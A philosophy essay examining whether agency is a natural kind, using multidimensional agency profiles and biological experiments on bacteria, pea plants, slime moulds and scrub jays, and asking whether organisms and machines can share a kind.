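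DiFrisco and Gawne allow that calling something an agent supports very basic predictions, such as that it will tend to avoid damage, unlike an ordinary object. They think this is useful only to people who know nothing about how the thing works. But supporting predictions is much of what we want from a natural kind. A vet who learns that her next patient is a horse knows what to expect before she examines it, although the word "horse" does not explain why the animal has hooves. If "agent" worked the same way, agency would not need to cause anything, and the causes could be the mechanisms that DiFrisco and Gawne prefer.

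### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, deny that agency is a property of individual systems. They think it emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer and the legal setting. On their view, anyone who asks how much agency a machine has misunderstands the concept, and they quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's remark that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They think we should study how people come to treat something as an agent.

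Some of their evidence comes from grammar. Some languages mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", and in some of these, such as Samoan, the marking can give anthropologists clues about whom speakers regard as agents. They also cite an experiment in which some people came to see a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not.

Timaite and Castelle follow the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman in dividing agency into two main dimensions. *Flexibility* covers controlling your behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. *Accountability* means that others can praise or blame you for what you do, and that you have rights and duties to act. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions from 1990s AI research with this account. All six included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's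 included any form of accountability, in that he expected an agent to return favours. Timaite and Castelle suggest a similar test for today's AI agents: whether you would give one a present and expect something back.

They also warn that a company could avoid blame for the harm its product does by persuading the public that the product is an agent. This is a reasonable worry whatever agency turns out to be. Their theory is less convincing because, although accountability depends on other people, much of flexibility does not. As they mention, California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars. Revoking it changed what the cars were allowed to do and who would answer for them, but not how well they steered. Similarly, Deep Blue would have beaten Kasparov even if nobody had thought of it as an agent.

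Attributing agency is also something that agents do, so if all agency came from attribution, we would need to know how the first attributor became an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues made a similar point about individuality. Timaite and Castelle could answer that people make one another agents by mutual recognition. That may be how people become accountable, but it does not explain how bacteria swam towards food long before people existed.

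Perhaps "agency" has two uses. Being an accountable agent may be like Boyd's example of legal marriage, since it requires both a capacity to control what one does and a community that holds one responsible for it. If so, Timaite and Castelle describe a partly conventional category, and there may still be a natural category of agency that does not depend on what anyone thinks.

### Describing a system without a verdict

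Someone who doubts that agency is a kind can still describe in detail how systems differ. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) proposes that we describe each system by its *agency profile*, which has five dimensions: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how far it can affect the world directly, how well it can plan for the long term, and how far it can act for reasons. Dung argues that such a profile is more informative than the alternatives.

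The comparison below includes a program that recommends videos. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, describes a typical one as a neural network that developers train to maximise the time users spend watching. The program's entries on Dung's dimensions are based on Crook's account, and the sheepdog's are rough estimates.

| Dimension | Video recommender | Sheepdog |
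|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High: its training fits all its choices to one objective | High: it gets the flock into the pen by whatever route is open |
| Autonomy | Low to moderate: nobody supervises it, but it acts only when a user does something | Moderate to high: it obeys commands at work but often acts unprompted |
| Direct impact | Low: it changes only what is on a screen | High: it moves sheep |
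| Long-term planning | Moderate: it compares sequences of recommendations by their effect on later viewing | Low: it seems to plan little beyond the present job |
| Acting for reasons | Very low, if this requires reflecting on goals | Unclear: it responds to its situation, but probably does not reflect on its goals |

Neither system is simply more of an agent than the other, because the recommender is better at planning and the dog has more autonomy and more direct impact. To rank them, we would have to decide how much each dimension matters, and we can't determine that from the profile.

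Placing systems on a single scale ranks them but hides how they differ. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) places AI agents on a sliding scale of autonomy and concludes that the risks outweigh the benefits at the top. This may be enough for a policy about very autonomous systems, but the recommender would come low on the scale, and Crook thinks it is risky for reasons the scale leaves out. People recognise agents mainly by their bodies and self-initiated movement, so a runner who meets a growling dog knows to be careful. A recommender gives no such warning, and the person watching may not notice that it is pursuing a goal at odds with her own.

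Biologists sometimes use a ladder of levels instead. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé 2024) starts with the basic activity of staying alive and adds levels for what changed during evolution, such as directed behaviour and then more flexible directed behaviour. This makes sense for organisms if each level builds on the ones below. But the recommender directs its behaviour flexibly without being alive, so it would qualify for a high level without qualifying for the lowest.

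Timaite and Castelle criticise other accounts with several dimensions for still treating agency as something an individual has, so they would object to Dung's approach too. But a profile could include how far people hold a system accountable, so their objection looks like a reason to add a dimension.

It is harder to decide which dimensions belong in a profile. Crook collected properties of agency from several disciplines and merged those that overlapped, leaving eight: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (reflecting on one's own goals and reasons), structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. Dung's five dimensions do not include embodiment or learning. Crook calls his selection "far from perfect", and it is hard to see how anyone could improve it without asking what the profile is for. A safety inspector and a zoologist could then use different lists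 without either being mistaken.

### What a kind would add

Calling agency a natural kind adds the prediction that its dimensions are correlated for a reason, as a used car's mileage and price are. A car with a high mileage will probably be cheap, because driving wears a car out. If agency is not a natural kind, its dimensions may be more like a car's mileage and colour, which are almost unrelated.

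Suppose we record only whether a system is high or low on each of five dimensions, which gives 32 possible profiles. In the invented population used earlier to explain blurred membership, where a mechanism operates in half of the things, about 46% have either all five traits or none. If the traits were just as common but occurred independently, only about 7% would. The kind therefore appears as a concentration of cases in a few profiles, with a small number of borderline cases spread across the profiles in between.

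The prediction matters most when a score is missing. Suppose tests show that a new AI system is highly goal-directed and plans months ahead, but nobody has checked whether it acts unprompted. Someone who has only the profile should leave the autonomy score blank. A cluster theorist should say that a high autonomy score is now more likely than it was before the tests, and she will be wrong if such systems turn out to be no more autonomous than others.

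A correlation alone would not prove her right. Planning usually means planning for some goal, so the two scores may rise together because one partly includes the other. The choice of cases can also produce a correlation, as when a survey of only mammals and rocks finds that agency goes with having a backbone. And if companies sell planning and autonomy together only because customers ask for both, the correlation will last only as long as that demand does. To rely on the correlation for untested systems, we need to know what causes it and whether that cause operates in them too.

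A cluster theorist also has a better way to choose the dimensions, because she can revise the list as Buckner does for cognition. If acting for reasons varied independently of the other dimensions, for example, she would drop it, however much it matters to moral philosophers. She could also find that too few dimensions go together to deserve the name of agency. In that case there would be nothing to describe beyond the profile. Whether that happens depends on what biologists find in organisms and what people who test AI systems find in machines.

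## Whether the properties of agency occur together in living things

If you measured the ears, tails and hooves of a few thousand horses and donkeys, you would find two clumps of similar animals with a few mules in between. You would find no such clumps in the height, weight and shoe size of a few thousand women. Tall women tend to be heavier and have bigger feet, so you could partly predict a woman's weight and shoe size from her height, but height varies continuously, with no natural point at which tall women begin. A cluster theorist needs agents to be more like horses, which form a kind, than like tall women, who do not.

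The earlier invented population, in which a sustaining mechanism is either on or off, shows what she should look for. Suppose instead that the mechanism's strength varies evenly, so that each of the five traits can have any probability from 0.2 to 0.9. Or suppose that there is no mechanism, and each trait occurs independently in 55% of things.

| The mechanism | Things with two or three of the five traits | Chance of the fifth trait after finding the other four |
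|---|---|---|
| On in half, off in half | 17% | 0.90 |
| Varies evenly from off to fully on | 44% | 0.75 |
| Does not exist | 61% | 0.55 |

If living things were spread evenly along a continuum, finding four traits in one would still make the fifth more likely, just as height helps predict weight. Things would have more or less agency, and it would be worth knowing how much. But many would fall in the middle, and there would be no reason to draw a boundary in one place instead of another. The cluster theorist can accept some borderline cases, since Boyd expected them, but her view requires that there be few of them.

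### Levin's continuum

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the developmental biologist Michael Levin (2022) argues that cognition runs continuously from the simplest systems to human beings, with no line separating true cognition from "just physics". His reasons are that evolution worked by gradual steps and that bioengineers can now combine parts of very different organisms, or of organisms and machines, into something in between.

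Levin places systems on an "axis of persuadability" according to the best way to change what they do, instead of drawing a line between agents and non-agents. To change a mechanical clock, you have to rebuild it, so you need to know how it works. You can change what a thermostat does by turning the dial, without knowing how it will reach the new temperature. You can train a dog with rewards without knowing how its brain stores the lesson, and you can change what a person does by giving her a good argument. Experiments determine where a system belongs on the axis. Levin warns against placing a system too high or too low. Attributing hopes to a thermostat does not help anyone control it, and rewiring a dog's brain to make it sit would be much harder than training it.

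Neither of Levin's reasons shows that intermediate cases are common. Horses and donkeys also descend by small steps from a common ancestor, and breeders can produce mules, but horses and donkeys still form two distinct clusters. An engineered creature shows that a combination of properties is possible, but not that it is common or that anything would sustain it outside a laboratory. Levin also denies that his axis is a single ladder, and says that it helps to formalise "major transitions" in cognitive capacity. Several properties might arrive together at such a transition. An animal that you can train with rewards, for instance, must notice the reward, want it and remember what it did to get it.

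Levin's arguments do count against the idea that agency has a sharp boundary. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell similarly told Quanta Magazine that fixed criteria for sorting things into agents and non-agents are unhelpful. A cluster theorist can agree with both of them and ask what else might make the properties occur together.

### What could hold the properties together

Biologists know of at least four processes that might do so, and each would tie together different properties.

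Living cells have to keep working to stay as they are. Even a person lying in bed makes and uses around 40 kilograms a day of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, by recycling a small supply. Metabolism therefore ties self-maintenance to goal-directedness, sensing and acting. A flow of energy alone isn't enough for agency. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman give the example of convection cells, which are patterns of flow in a heated fluid that can persist when someone moves the walls of the container. Few people think these are agents. On Desmond and Huneman's definition, an agent must itself be a cause of reaching its goal, and convection cells do nothing to find more heat.

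Natural selection favours combinations of properties that are useful together, such as moving and seeing, but it also separates them when one is no longer worth maintaining. A sea squirt larva swims, steering with a simple eye and brain. As it becomes an adult, it fastens itself to a rock for life and breaks down much of its nervous system. Selection should favour learning only in some conditions. The plant biologist Kasey Markel points out that learning is useful where the surroundings contain patterns that the organism's instincts do not already exploit.

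Development mainly explains unity of purpose. An animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes. Most of them leave no descendants outside the body, so they can pass on their genes only by helping it reproduce. Cancer results when a mutation makes some cells multiply in a way that harms the body. Development also rebuilds the connections between senses and muscles in each generation, which is why what we learn about one fox applies so well to others.

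Nervous systems carry signals quickly between distant parts of a body, and their connections change with use. They would link learning, internal models and planning, since all three draw on a record of which events usually follow others.

The first two processes operate in every cell that grows and divides, but only animals have nervous systems, and some animals, such as sponges, have none. If these are the right mechanisms, self-maintenance, goal-directedness, sensing and acting should occur together in almost all living things, while learning, models and planning should occur mostly in animals. Experiments on four very different organisms partly test this prediction.

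### A bacterium

In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg measured how long a memory *E. coli* uses to swim up a chemical gradient. They stuck each cell to a glass surface by a single flagellum, so that the motor spun the cell body and they could see which way the motor was turning. Then they changed the concentration of an attractant around the cells. The cells responded to the difference between the concentration over the last second and over the three seconds before it, so the memory covers about four seconds. This memory helps the cell steer, but the experiment gives no sign that experience has a lasting effect on how the cell steers.

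Bacteria can also appear to anticipate. In the gut, *E. coli* usually meets the sugar lactose before it meets maltose, and in 2009 Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported that lactose switches on some of the genes for using maltose. After about 500 generations with lactose and no maltose, the bacteria had lost this response. Pavlov's dogs also stopped salivating when the signal no longer meant food, but they were the same dogs that had learned the response, whereas in the bacteria mutation and selection had changed the lineage rather than any single cell. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, report that some researchers call results like this learning, and others call them adaptation because the bacteria evolved the response over many generations. The second description seems better, because the order of sugars in the gut is represented, if anywhere,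 in the genes of the population.

### A pea plant

Plants are known to grow towards light. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) put ten pea seedlings in Y-shaped tubes with a blue light fixed on one arm, and all ten grew into that arm. They also claimed that peas can learn that a signal predicts light, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a signal predicted food.

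The signal was a breeze from a small fan. For three days, 45 seedlings had three sessions a day in which the fan started an hour before the light. The light came from the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and from the opposite arm for others. The arms changed between sessions so that only the fan predicted where the light would be. On the fourth day, 26 of the seedlings got the fan alone and the other 19 got neither fan nor light. All 19 grew towards the place where they had last had light. Of the 26, 62% in one training group and 69% in the other grew towards the arm where the fan predicted light, although the last light had come from the other arm.

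The percentages amount to 17 of 26 seedlings following the fan. If pea plants chose an arm at random, at least 17 would do so about one time in twelve. The result is therefore impressive only if untrained growth is as reliable as it was in the 19 control seedlings.

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and an observer who did not know which treatment each plant had received. His control plants grew only slightly more often towards the last light. Plants that got the fan did not differ significantly from their controls, whether the fan and light had been on the same arm (61 plants against 60, p = 0.335) or on opposite arms (42 against 40, p = 0.387). He had to use a different variety of pea, and he excluded about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020),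 in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, called his protocol unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, argued that the differences between the set-ups could not explain his result.

Later studies have claimed more for plants. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) kept mimosas on a cycle of two days with light and one without. Over 15 days the plants came to move more in the dark hours before light was due, and less before a dark day. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports that after tomato plants received ultrasound together with drought stress, one stimulus alone produced the gene activity typical of the other. These results may hold up, but *Debunking a myth*,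 which is sceptical of claims about plant minds, reports that a review of plant conditioning experiments, most of them from the 1960s, found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results.

*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* suggests that disputes about plant intelligence are less about evidence than about how to describe it. This is fair for the electrical signals that spread through a wounded plant, since all sides accept that they occur. But the dispute over the peas is about the evidence itself, namely which way they grew.

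### A slime mould

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends much of its life as one large cell with millions of nuclei. It has no nervous system, but the evidence that it learns is stronger than the evidence that peas do.

Boisseau and colleagues made slime moulds crawl across a bridge of jelly every day to reach food. The bridge contained quinine for 140 slime moulds and caffeine for 70, both of which slime moulds avoid, while 200 served as controls. On the first day the controls entered a plain bridge after about an hour and crossed it in another hour. Those facing quinine waited two and a half hours and took four hours to cross. Over five days their crossing speed doubled. This is habituation, a simple form of learning in which an organism stops reacting to something that turns out not to matter.

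A tired or numbed slime mould might behave the same way, so on the sixth day the experimenters gave some of them the other chemical. Slime moulds used to quinine still recoiled from caffeine, and those used to caffeine still recoiled from quinine. After two days with plain bridges, the aversion to quinine had fully returned and the aversion to caffeine had partly returned.

The slime mould also keeps a record outside its body, in the form of a slime trail that it avoids when it meets it again. Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, put a U-shaped barrier between slime moulds and sugar. On clean jelly, 23 of 24 reached the sugar within five days. On jelly that the experimenters had already covered in slime, which hid each one's own trail, only 8 of 24 did. Without the barrier, the extra slime made no measurable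 difference, so it was not simply repelling them.

*Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes two slime mould studies with conflicting results. In one, the slime moulds got used to salt and seemed to store the memory as salt inside the cell, but in the other, a year later, repeated exposure made them more likely to avoid it. Reid also describes slime moulds exposed to cold, dry air at regular intervals. After three bouts, they slowed down when the fourth was due, even though it did not come.

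This looks like a simple internal model of when things happen. But a slime mould in a maze doesn't plan its route in advance. It fills all the passages and then withdraws from the longer ones, so it compares routes by trying them all at once.

### A scrub jay

Scrub jays are North American birds that hide food and come back for it. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide peanuts and wax worms. Jays prefer the worms, but the worms rot. Jays that had the chance to learn this looked first where they had hidden the worms when they returned after four hours, and where they had hidden the peanuts when they returned after 124 hours. Jays that had never come across rotten worms looked first for the worms both times. The experimenters had removed all the food before the test, so the birds could not have smelled it. They had to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

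In 2007 Clayton's group tested whether jays plan. Each bird spent some mornings in a room where it got breakfast and others in a room where it did not. Then one evening the researchers unexpectedly gave each bird pine nuts, which it could hide in either room. The jays hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast. Sceptics have suggested that jays may just tend to spread food evenly between places, which would not require thinking about the next morning. That explanation is possible, but it is hard to think of a similar test of planning that would be worth trying on a pea plant.

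### Which properties come apart

| Property | *E. coli* | Pea | Slime mould | Scrub jay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-maintenance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensing and acting | Yes | Yes, mostly by growing | Yes | Yes |
| Learning | Disputed | Disputed | Habituation | Many kinds |
| Internal models | A four-second comparison | A daily clock | Expects regular events | What, where and when |
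| Planning | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Probably |
| Unity of purpose | Yes | Loose: a cutting can become a new plant | Loose: a fragment can become a new individual | Yes |

Among the four, self-maintenance is common without planning, but planning occurs only with both self-maintenance and learning. So the properties are nested, neither varying independently nor always occurring together.

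*Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, by Newman, Benítez and colleagues, describes agency as five *independent* properties: keeping up a boundary, having a drive to maintain oneself, exploring and reacting to the environment, forming relations with other agents, and doing idiosyncratic things that serve no standard purpose. It also attributes agency to all living systems, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the five properties varied independently of one another. Perhaps "independent" means only that none of the properties follows from another by definition. That is compatible with a cluster, and in fact a cluster requires it, because properties linked by definition, such as being a bachelor and being unmarried, need no mechanism to explain why they occur together.

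Learning seems to divide into habituation and learning by association. Habituation occurs in sea slugs, slime moulds and people, and *Habituation as optimal filtering* cites evidence that no single mechanism produces it in all of them. The mechanism in slime moulds is still unclear, according to *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*. By the procedure Buckner uses for cognition, habituation would then be a poor member of an agency cluster, because we could infer little about an organism's other properties from finding it. Learning by association is a better candidate. Markel notes that researchers have consistently reported it only in animals.

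Goal-directedness also occurs outside organisms. Babcock and McShea give the example of the rails of Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean, where these birds evolved flightlessness more than once. They think the lineage was goal-directed because it tended towards the same end each time, but was not an agent because the direction came from the island's ecology. If one accepts this rather generous use of "goal", the example shows again that goal-directedness is too widespread to separate agents from everything else.

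### Viruses and colonies

A virus outside a cell is a packet of genes in a protein coat and does nothing to maintain itself. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, reports Alvaro Moreno's view that viruses lack the autonomy of true agents. Newman and colleagues leave the question open.

Viruses can respond to their surroundings when they are inside a cell. In 2017 Rotem Sorek's group found that some viruses that infect bacteria cause the host to release a small molecule during each infection. When enough of it has built up, newly arrived viruses tend to lie dormant in the bacterium's DNA instead of multiplying and killing it. This makes sense because a high level of the molecule means that few healthy bacteria are left. But the virus relies on the cell's machinery and energy to do all of this, and some biologists regard the infected cell, not the particle, as the virus's living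 form. If they are right, the agent in this case has a metabolism.

Viruses have undergone natural selection for as long as almost anything has, and they have acquired some sophisticated responses, but not the other properties of agency. This suggests that selection alone does not hold the cluster together, and that metabolism helps to do so.

Insect colonies raise the opposite problem, because they have more of the properties of agency than one might expect of a crowd. Honeybees keep the part of the hive where their young develop at about 35 °C by shivering when it is cold and by fanning and spreading water when it is hot. Reid and colleagues describe ant trails as the colony's collective memory. Their review also compares how ant colonies and slime moulds performed on the same maze, which has more than 32,000 routes. The ants were more likely to settle quickly on the best route, but they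 adapted less well when the experimenters changed the maze.

A flock of starlings moves as one, but unlike a honeybee colony, it doesn't store food or repair anything. The difference probably comes from the mechanisms that shape a colony. Most worker bees never reproduce, so they pass on their genes mainly through the colony's success, and when a worker does lay an egg, other workers usually eat it. Colonies compete with one another, and each grows from a queen and the workers that left the old nest with her. These processes shape a colony roughly as development and selection shape a body. It is therefore reasonable to treat a honeybee colony as an agent, or at least as a much better candidate than a flock, and this is compatible with each bee being an agent too.

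### One cluster, several, or life under another name

Ball suggests that agency might be one of the defining characteristics of living things. If so, "agent" may be just another word for "organism". This is largely right for the properties that the bacterium shares with the jay. Learning that a newly discovered microbe is an agent would tell you very little that you could not have guessed from its being alive. These properties also clearly overlap with the list that Chiong used for life.

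Life and the broad cluster still differ in some cases. A bacterial spore can lie dormant for years with hardly any detectable metabolism. It is alive in the sense that it can revive, but it pursues nothing in the meantime. A honeybee colony regulates its temperature whether or not biologists decide that a colony is a living thing in its own right. These cases are too few to show that the broad cluster is much more than life.

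The narrower cluster of learning by association, internal models and planning is more informative. If you learn that an animal hides food according to how fast it rots, you can expect it to learn other associations and to cope with some unfamiliar obstacles, which you could not infer just from knowing that it is alive. So the four organisms best fit a nested pattern, in which metabolism and selection sustain a broad cluster, and a narrower cluster within it depends on nervous systems. Both clusters can be kinds, just as horses and mammals are both kinds.

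Octopuses provide some evidence that a mechanism, and not just shared ancestry, explains the narrower cluster. All mammals might learn and plan because one ancestor did, in which case a hundred species of mammal would count as little more than one observation. But the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, and octopuses evolved their large brains separately. They learn well and remember where things are, and some carry halves of coconut shells across the sea floor to hide in later. Similar properties therefore seem to have come together at least twice.

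It is less clear that few living things fall in the middle. Nematode worms with about 300 nerve cells can learn by association, and insects, fish and many other animals lie between them and jays. Within the animals, the properties may increase gradually together, like height and weight. The gap between animals and everything else could also shrink if someone replicated the results on peas. Psychologists have spent far more time testing rats, pigeons and crows than jellyfish, so any clump may partly reflect which animals they study. Telling a clump from a gradient would require scoring a wide range of lineages on separate tests for each property, which nobody seems to have done. Henry Potter told Quanta Magazine that developing ways to measure the different dimensions of agency would be the main way to make it a scientific concept.

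Every organism that plans also maintains itself, but even a perfect survey of living things would not show why. This might be because a planner needs something at stake, or just because brains grow only in living bodies. Biologists would normally decide between these explanations by finding a case of planning without self-maintenance, and no organism can provide one.

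## Whether organisms and machines must share a mechanism to share a kind

Every organism depends on metabolism, so biologists cannot study one that plans without it. Engineers could build a machine that does. But the machine's properties would have different causes from an animal's, so someone could object that it belongs to a separate kind and that studying it would teach us nothing about agents. To judge that objection, we need to know whether two groups that have the same properties for different reasons are one kind or two.

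The example of jade suggests that organisms and machines with different mechanisms belong to different kinds, even if they behave alike. Jade is two minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, usually with some iron. Both are often green, take a high polish and are tough enough to carve into thin shapes, so carvers can use them for much the same work. But jadeite is denser and slightly harder, so predicting the density of nephrite from measurements of jadeite would give the wrong answer. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade in 1992 to argue that a category covering two such different things is not projectible, meaning that findings about some members do not reliably extend to the others.

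Eyes suggest the opposite. Squid and humans both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses light on a retina. Their last common ancestor probably had at most a simple patch of light-sensitive cells, so each line evolved its lens separately. In a human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot, whereas in a squid's eye they run behind the retina, so there is no blind spot. Biologists still group the two together, with good reason, since in both a narrower pupil makes the image dimmer and a bigger eye of the same design can show finer detail.

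The two examples are less clear-cut than philosophers tend to suggest. Jadeite and nephrite are both tough because their crystals interlock tightly, so jade's best-known property has much the same cause in each. Squid and humans evolved their lenses separately, but closely related genes help start eye development in both.

### How much of a mechanism two things must share

Buckner's rule is that the members of a cluster kind share at least one mechanism that explains a good number of their properties. It classifies eyes and jade much as scientists do. Squid and human eyes count as a kind because their lenses bend light in the same way, which explains much of what they have in common. Jade's interlocking crystals explain its toughness but not its colour or density, so too few of its properties have a common cause for it to count as a kind.

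De Canson has a stricter rule for diseases, on which two cases of illness are the same disease if and only if the same mechanism underlies them. In multiple sclerosis, for example, immune cells damage myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres, leaving plaques that disrupt nerve signals. This process explains why a patient loses vision, why lesions show on her brain scan, and why drugs that suppress the immune system often help. De Canson does not count "fever of unknown origin" as a disease, because the patients it groups together share only a symptom.

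She also separates the mechanism that underlies a disease from the events that led to it. Smoking may cause lung cancer in one person and heart disease in another, but that shared history does not make them the same disease. De Canson's rule would classify animals and machines by how their abilities work now, so the fact that an animal's abilities come from evolution and a machine's from engineers would not by itself put them in different kinds.

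It is not always clear, though, whether two things work in the same way. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention plays a part in choosing which mechanisms define a kind, deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type, and deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins. If so, cluster theorists can't settle a dispute about kinds just by pointing to mechanisms, because the two sides may also disagree about how to divide the mechanisms.

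The second point may lead to a regress. Slater's liver cells and his wife's are the same kind of cell, but each liver has its own mechanisms, so the theory must say that these mechanisms are of one type. If mechanism types are themselves cluster kinds, they need further mechanisms to unite them, and so on. Slater allows that the series might sometimes end in something with an essence, but he sees no reason to think it always does, since biology tends to be as varied at lower levels as at higher ones.

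De Canson accepts part of Craver's argument but denies that it does much harm. In relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, some immune cells help to repair the myelin, and symptoms ease for a time. In the primary-progressive form, on her account, this repair never happens. A doctor can describe the mechanism broadly, as immune damage to myelin, and count one disease, or describe it in more detail and count two. De Canson thinks that medicine needs both descriptions and that neither is uniquely correct. But nobody can choose a description that groups multiple sclerosis with heart disease and nothing else, because no mechanism is shared by those two conditions alone. We choose among existing groupings according to our interests, but our interests do not create new ones.

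This is a good answer for diseases, where the candidate groupings nest inside one another, but it leaves open how general a description can become before it stops describing a mechanism. A doctor can work out which drugs to try from "immune cells damage myelin", but not from "something goes wrong in the body", which covers multiple sclerosis and heart disease equally well. To identify a shared mechanism, a description that covers both a brain and a computer has to be closer in specificity to the first example than the second.

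Scientists have also split categories when they found different mechanisms behind them. After his brain operation, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, yet over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Psychologists concluded that remembering facts and learning skills depend on different brain structures. Many neuroscientists assume that such a discovery obliges them to split the category, but Craver (2004) argues in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting* that this inference has limits. The philosopher Paul Griffiths even proposed that psychologists stop using the word "emotion", because he thought the states we call emotions had too little in common for a single science. Someone who found that animals and machines plan by different means might propose the same for "agent".

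### Stability without a mechanism

Slater would avoid these disputes by dropping mechanisms from the theory. He thinks a mechanism matters only because it can keep properties together reliably, and properties may stay together without one. He describes two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, that biologists at first thought were physically identical. They do not interbreed in nature, so no exchange of genes keeps them similar. They are alike because they share a common ancestor and little has happened since to make them differ.

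A cluster theorist could answer that heredity is the mechanism, since flies copy their genes into their offspring. Slater replies that the copying is also imprecise enough to provide the variation evolution needs. Crediting heredity with keeping flies alike whenever they happen to stay alike explains nothing. Slater also quotes with approval a more general point from the philosopher Peter Lipton, that it is unclear why properties held together by an essence should be easier to learn about than properties that simply stay together.

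Slater instead asks whether the properties would still indicate one another if circumstances changed in ways that matter to the people using the category. Suppose an investigator studies 100 things that plan, 90 animals and 10 machines. All 100 learn and have internal models, but only the animals have a metabolism. If she ignores the difference between the groups, she will conclude that a thing that plans has a 90% chance of having a metabolism. If a factory then builds 80 more of these machines, the chance falls to 50%, but everything that plans still learns and has internal models.

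Slater notes that an ecologist has to consider what would happen if the number of predators rose, because eventually it will. The investigator should consider a rise in the number of machines for the same reason. The link between planning and metabolism would not hold after such a rise, but the links among planning, learning and models would. So on Slater's view these three could define a kind that includes both animals and machines, but metabolism could not be part of its cluster. He would also want to know whether the links hold under other likely changes. If the factory's next model planned but could not learn, learning would have to be dropped from the cluster too.

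Slater's view makes some kinds relative to a field of inquiry. The properties of jade that matter to a carver go together reliably enough for her work, so jade might be a kind for carvers but not for mineralogists. Some philosophers will think that this makes it too easy for a category to count as a natural kind. Slater answers that we can still be wrong about whether properties go together, whatever our interests are, and that a category such as the electron might serve any science that needed it. Valero, who identifies naturalness with projectibility alone, could say that the electron is far more natural than jade.

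### Kinds whose members differ

Members of the same kind can also look very different, which Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen raised as a difficulty for Boyd's theory in 2005. Many species are polymorphic, like the wasps whose males have no sting. In some deep-sea anglerfish, the female is many times larger than the male and has a glowing lure and a huge mouth, both of which he lacks. He bites into her skin, his body fuses with hers, and he lives off her blood. In 1922 a biologist found two small fish attached to a female and took them for her young. Three years later Charles Tate Regan recognised that such fish were males.

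The species reliably produces two forms, male and female, so we can't treat the male as a defective exception, like a horse born with three legs. Biologists want to know what keeps the two forms different as much as what keeps the members of each form alike. Ereshefsky and Matthen argued that a theory of kinds that explains only similarity leaves out these differences.

Boyd suggested that the cluster could include conditional properties, such as, for anglerfish, being tiny if male and having a lure if female. This gives the right list, but nobody could have written it before learning that the two forms belong to one species. Conditional properties would also make it far too easy to admit machines. We could say that an agent has a metabolism if it is an animal and a power supply if it is a machine, or even that it lies still if it is a stone. The conditionals are justified for anglerfish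 because one set of parents produces both forms and neither can reproduce without the other, but no similar process produces both animals and machines.

If a kind's members can lack many of its properties, the list of properties doesn't determine what the members are. Mechanisms may not determine it either, since they also vary. Thomas Reydon uses functional kinds to address this problem in *How to Fix Kind Membership* (2009). He argues that they support explanations of how a mechanism operates, although philosophers often contrast them with natural kinds on the grounds that only natural kinds support explanations. For example, a physiologist explains the circulation of the blood by saying that the heart pumps it. During some operations a heart-lung machine does the pumping instead, and most of her explanation still applies. Ereshefsky and Reydon later object in *Scientific kinds* (2014)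 that Boyd's theory neglects many kinds.

The pump example also shows that a shared role supports only some predictions. Someone who knows that the machine does the heart's job can predict that blood will reach the brain, but has no reason to expect the machine to have a heart attack or to beat faster when the patient is afraid. A role also requires a larger system. For hearts that system is the body, but it is harder to say what larger system gives a bacterium the role of an agent. Traders are an easier case, because economists explain prices by what buyers and sellers do, and a program that buys low and sells high can play a trader's part in that explanation.

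Nathan and Borghini argue in *Development and natural kinds* that form, role and history, even together, sometimes fail to distinguish one biological trait from another, and that we also need to know how the trait develops in the individual. One of their examples is serial homology, in which a body repeats a part, such as a vertebra.

Serpico and Guala give time a larger role, defining a kind by the path its members follow rather than by their properties at any one moment. The path begins at a tipping point, where a system that could have developed in several ways takes one of them, and the path then becomes hard to leave. For instance, chemical changes may push a group of cells onto the path to cancer, and the cells can stay on it after the original cause has gone. A newborn and an adult have few properties in common, but they belong to the same kind because they are on the same path. This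 account helps explain how members of different ages can share a kind, though it less obviously does so for members of different sexes.

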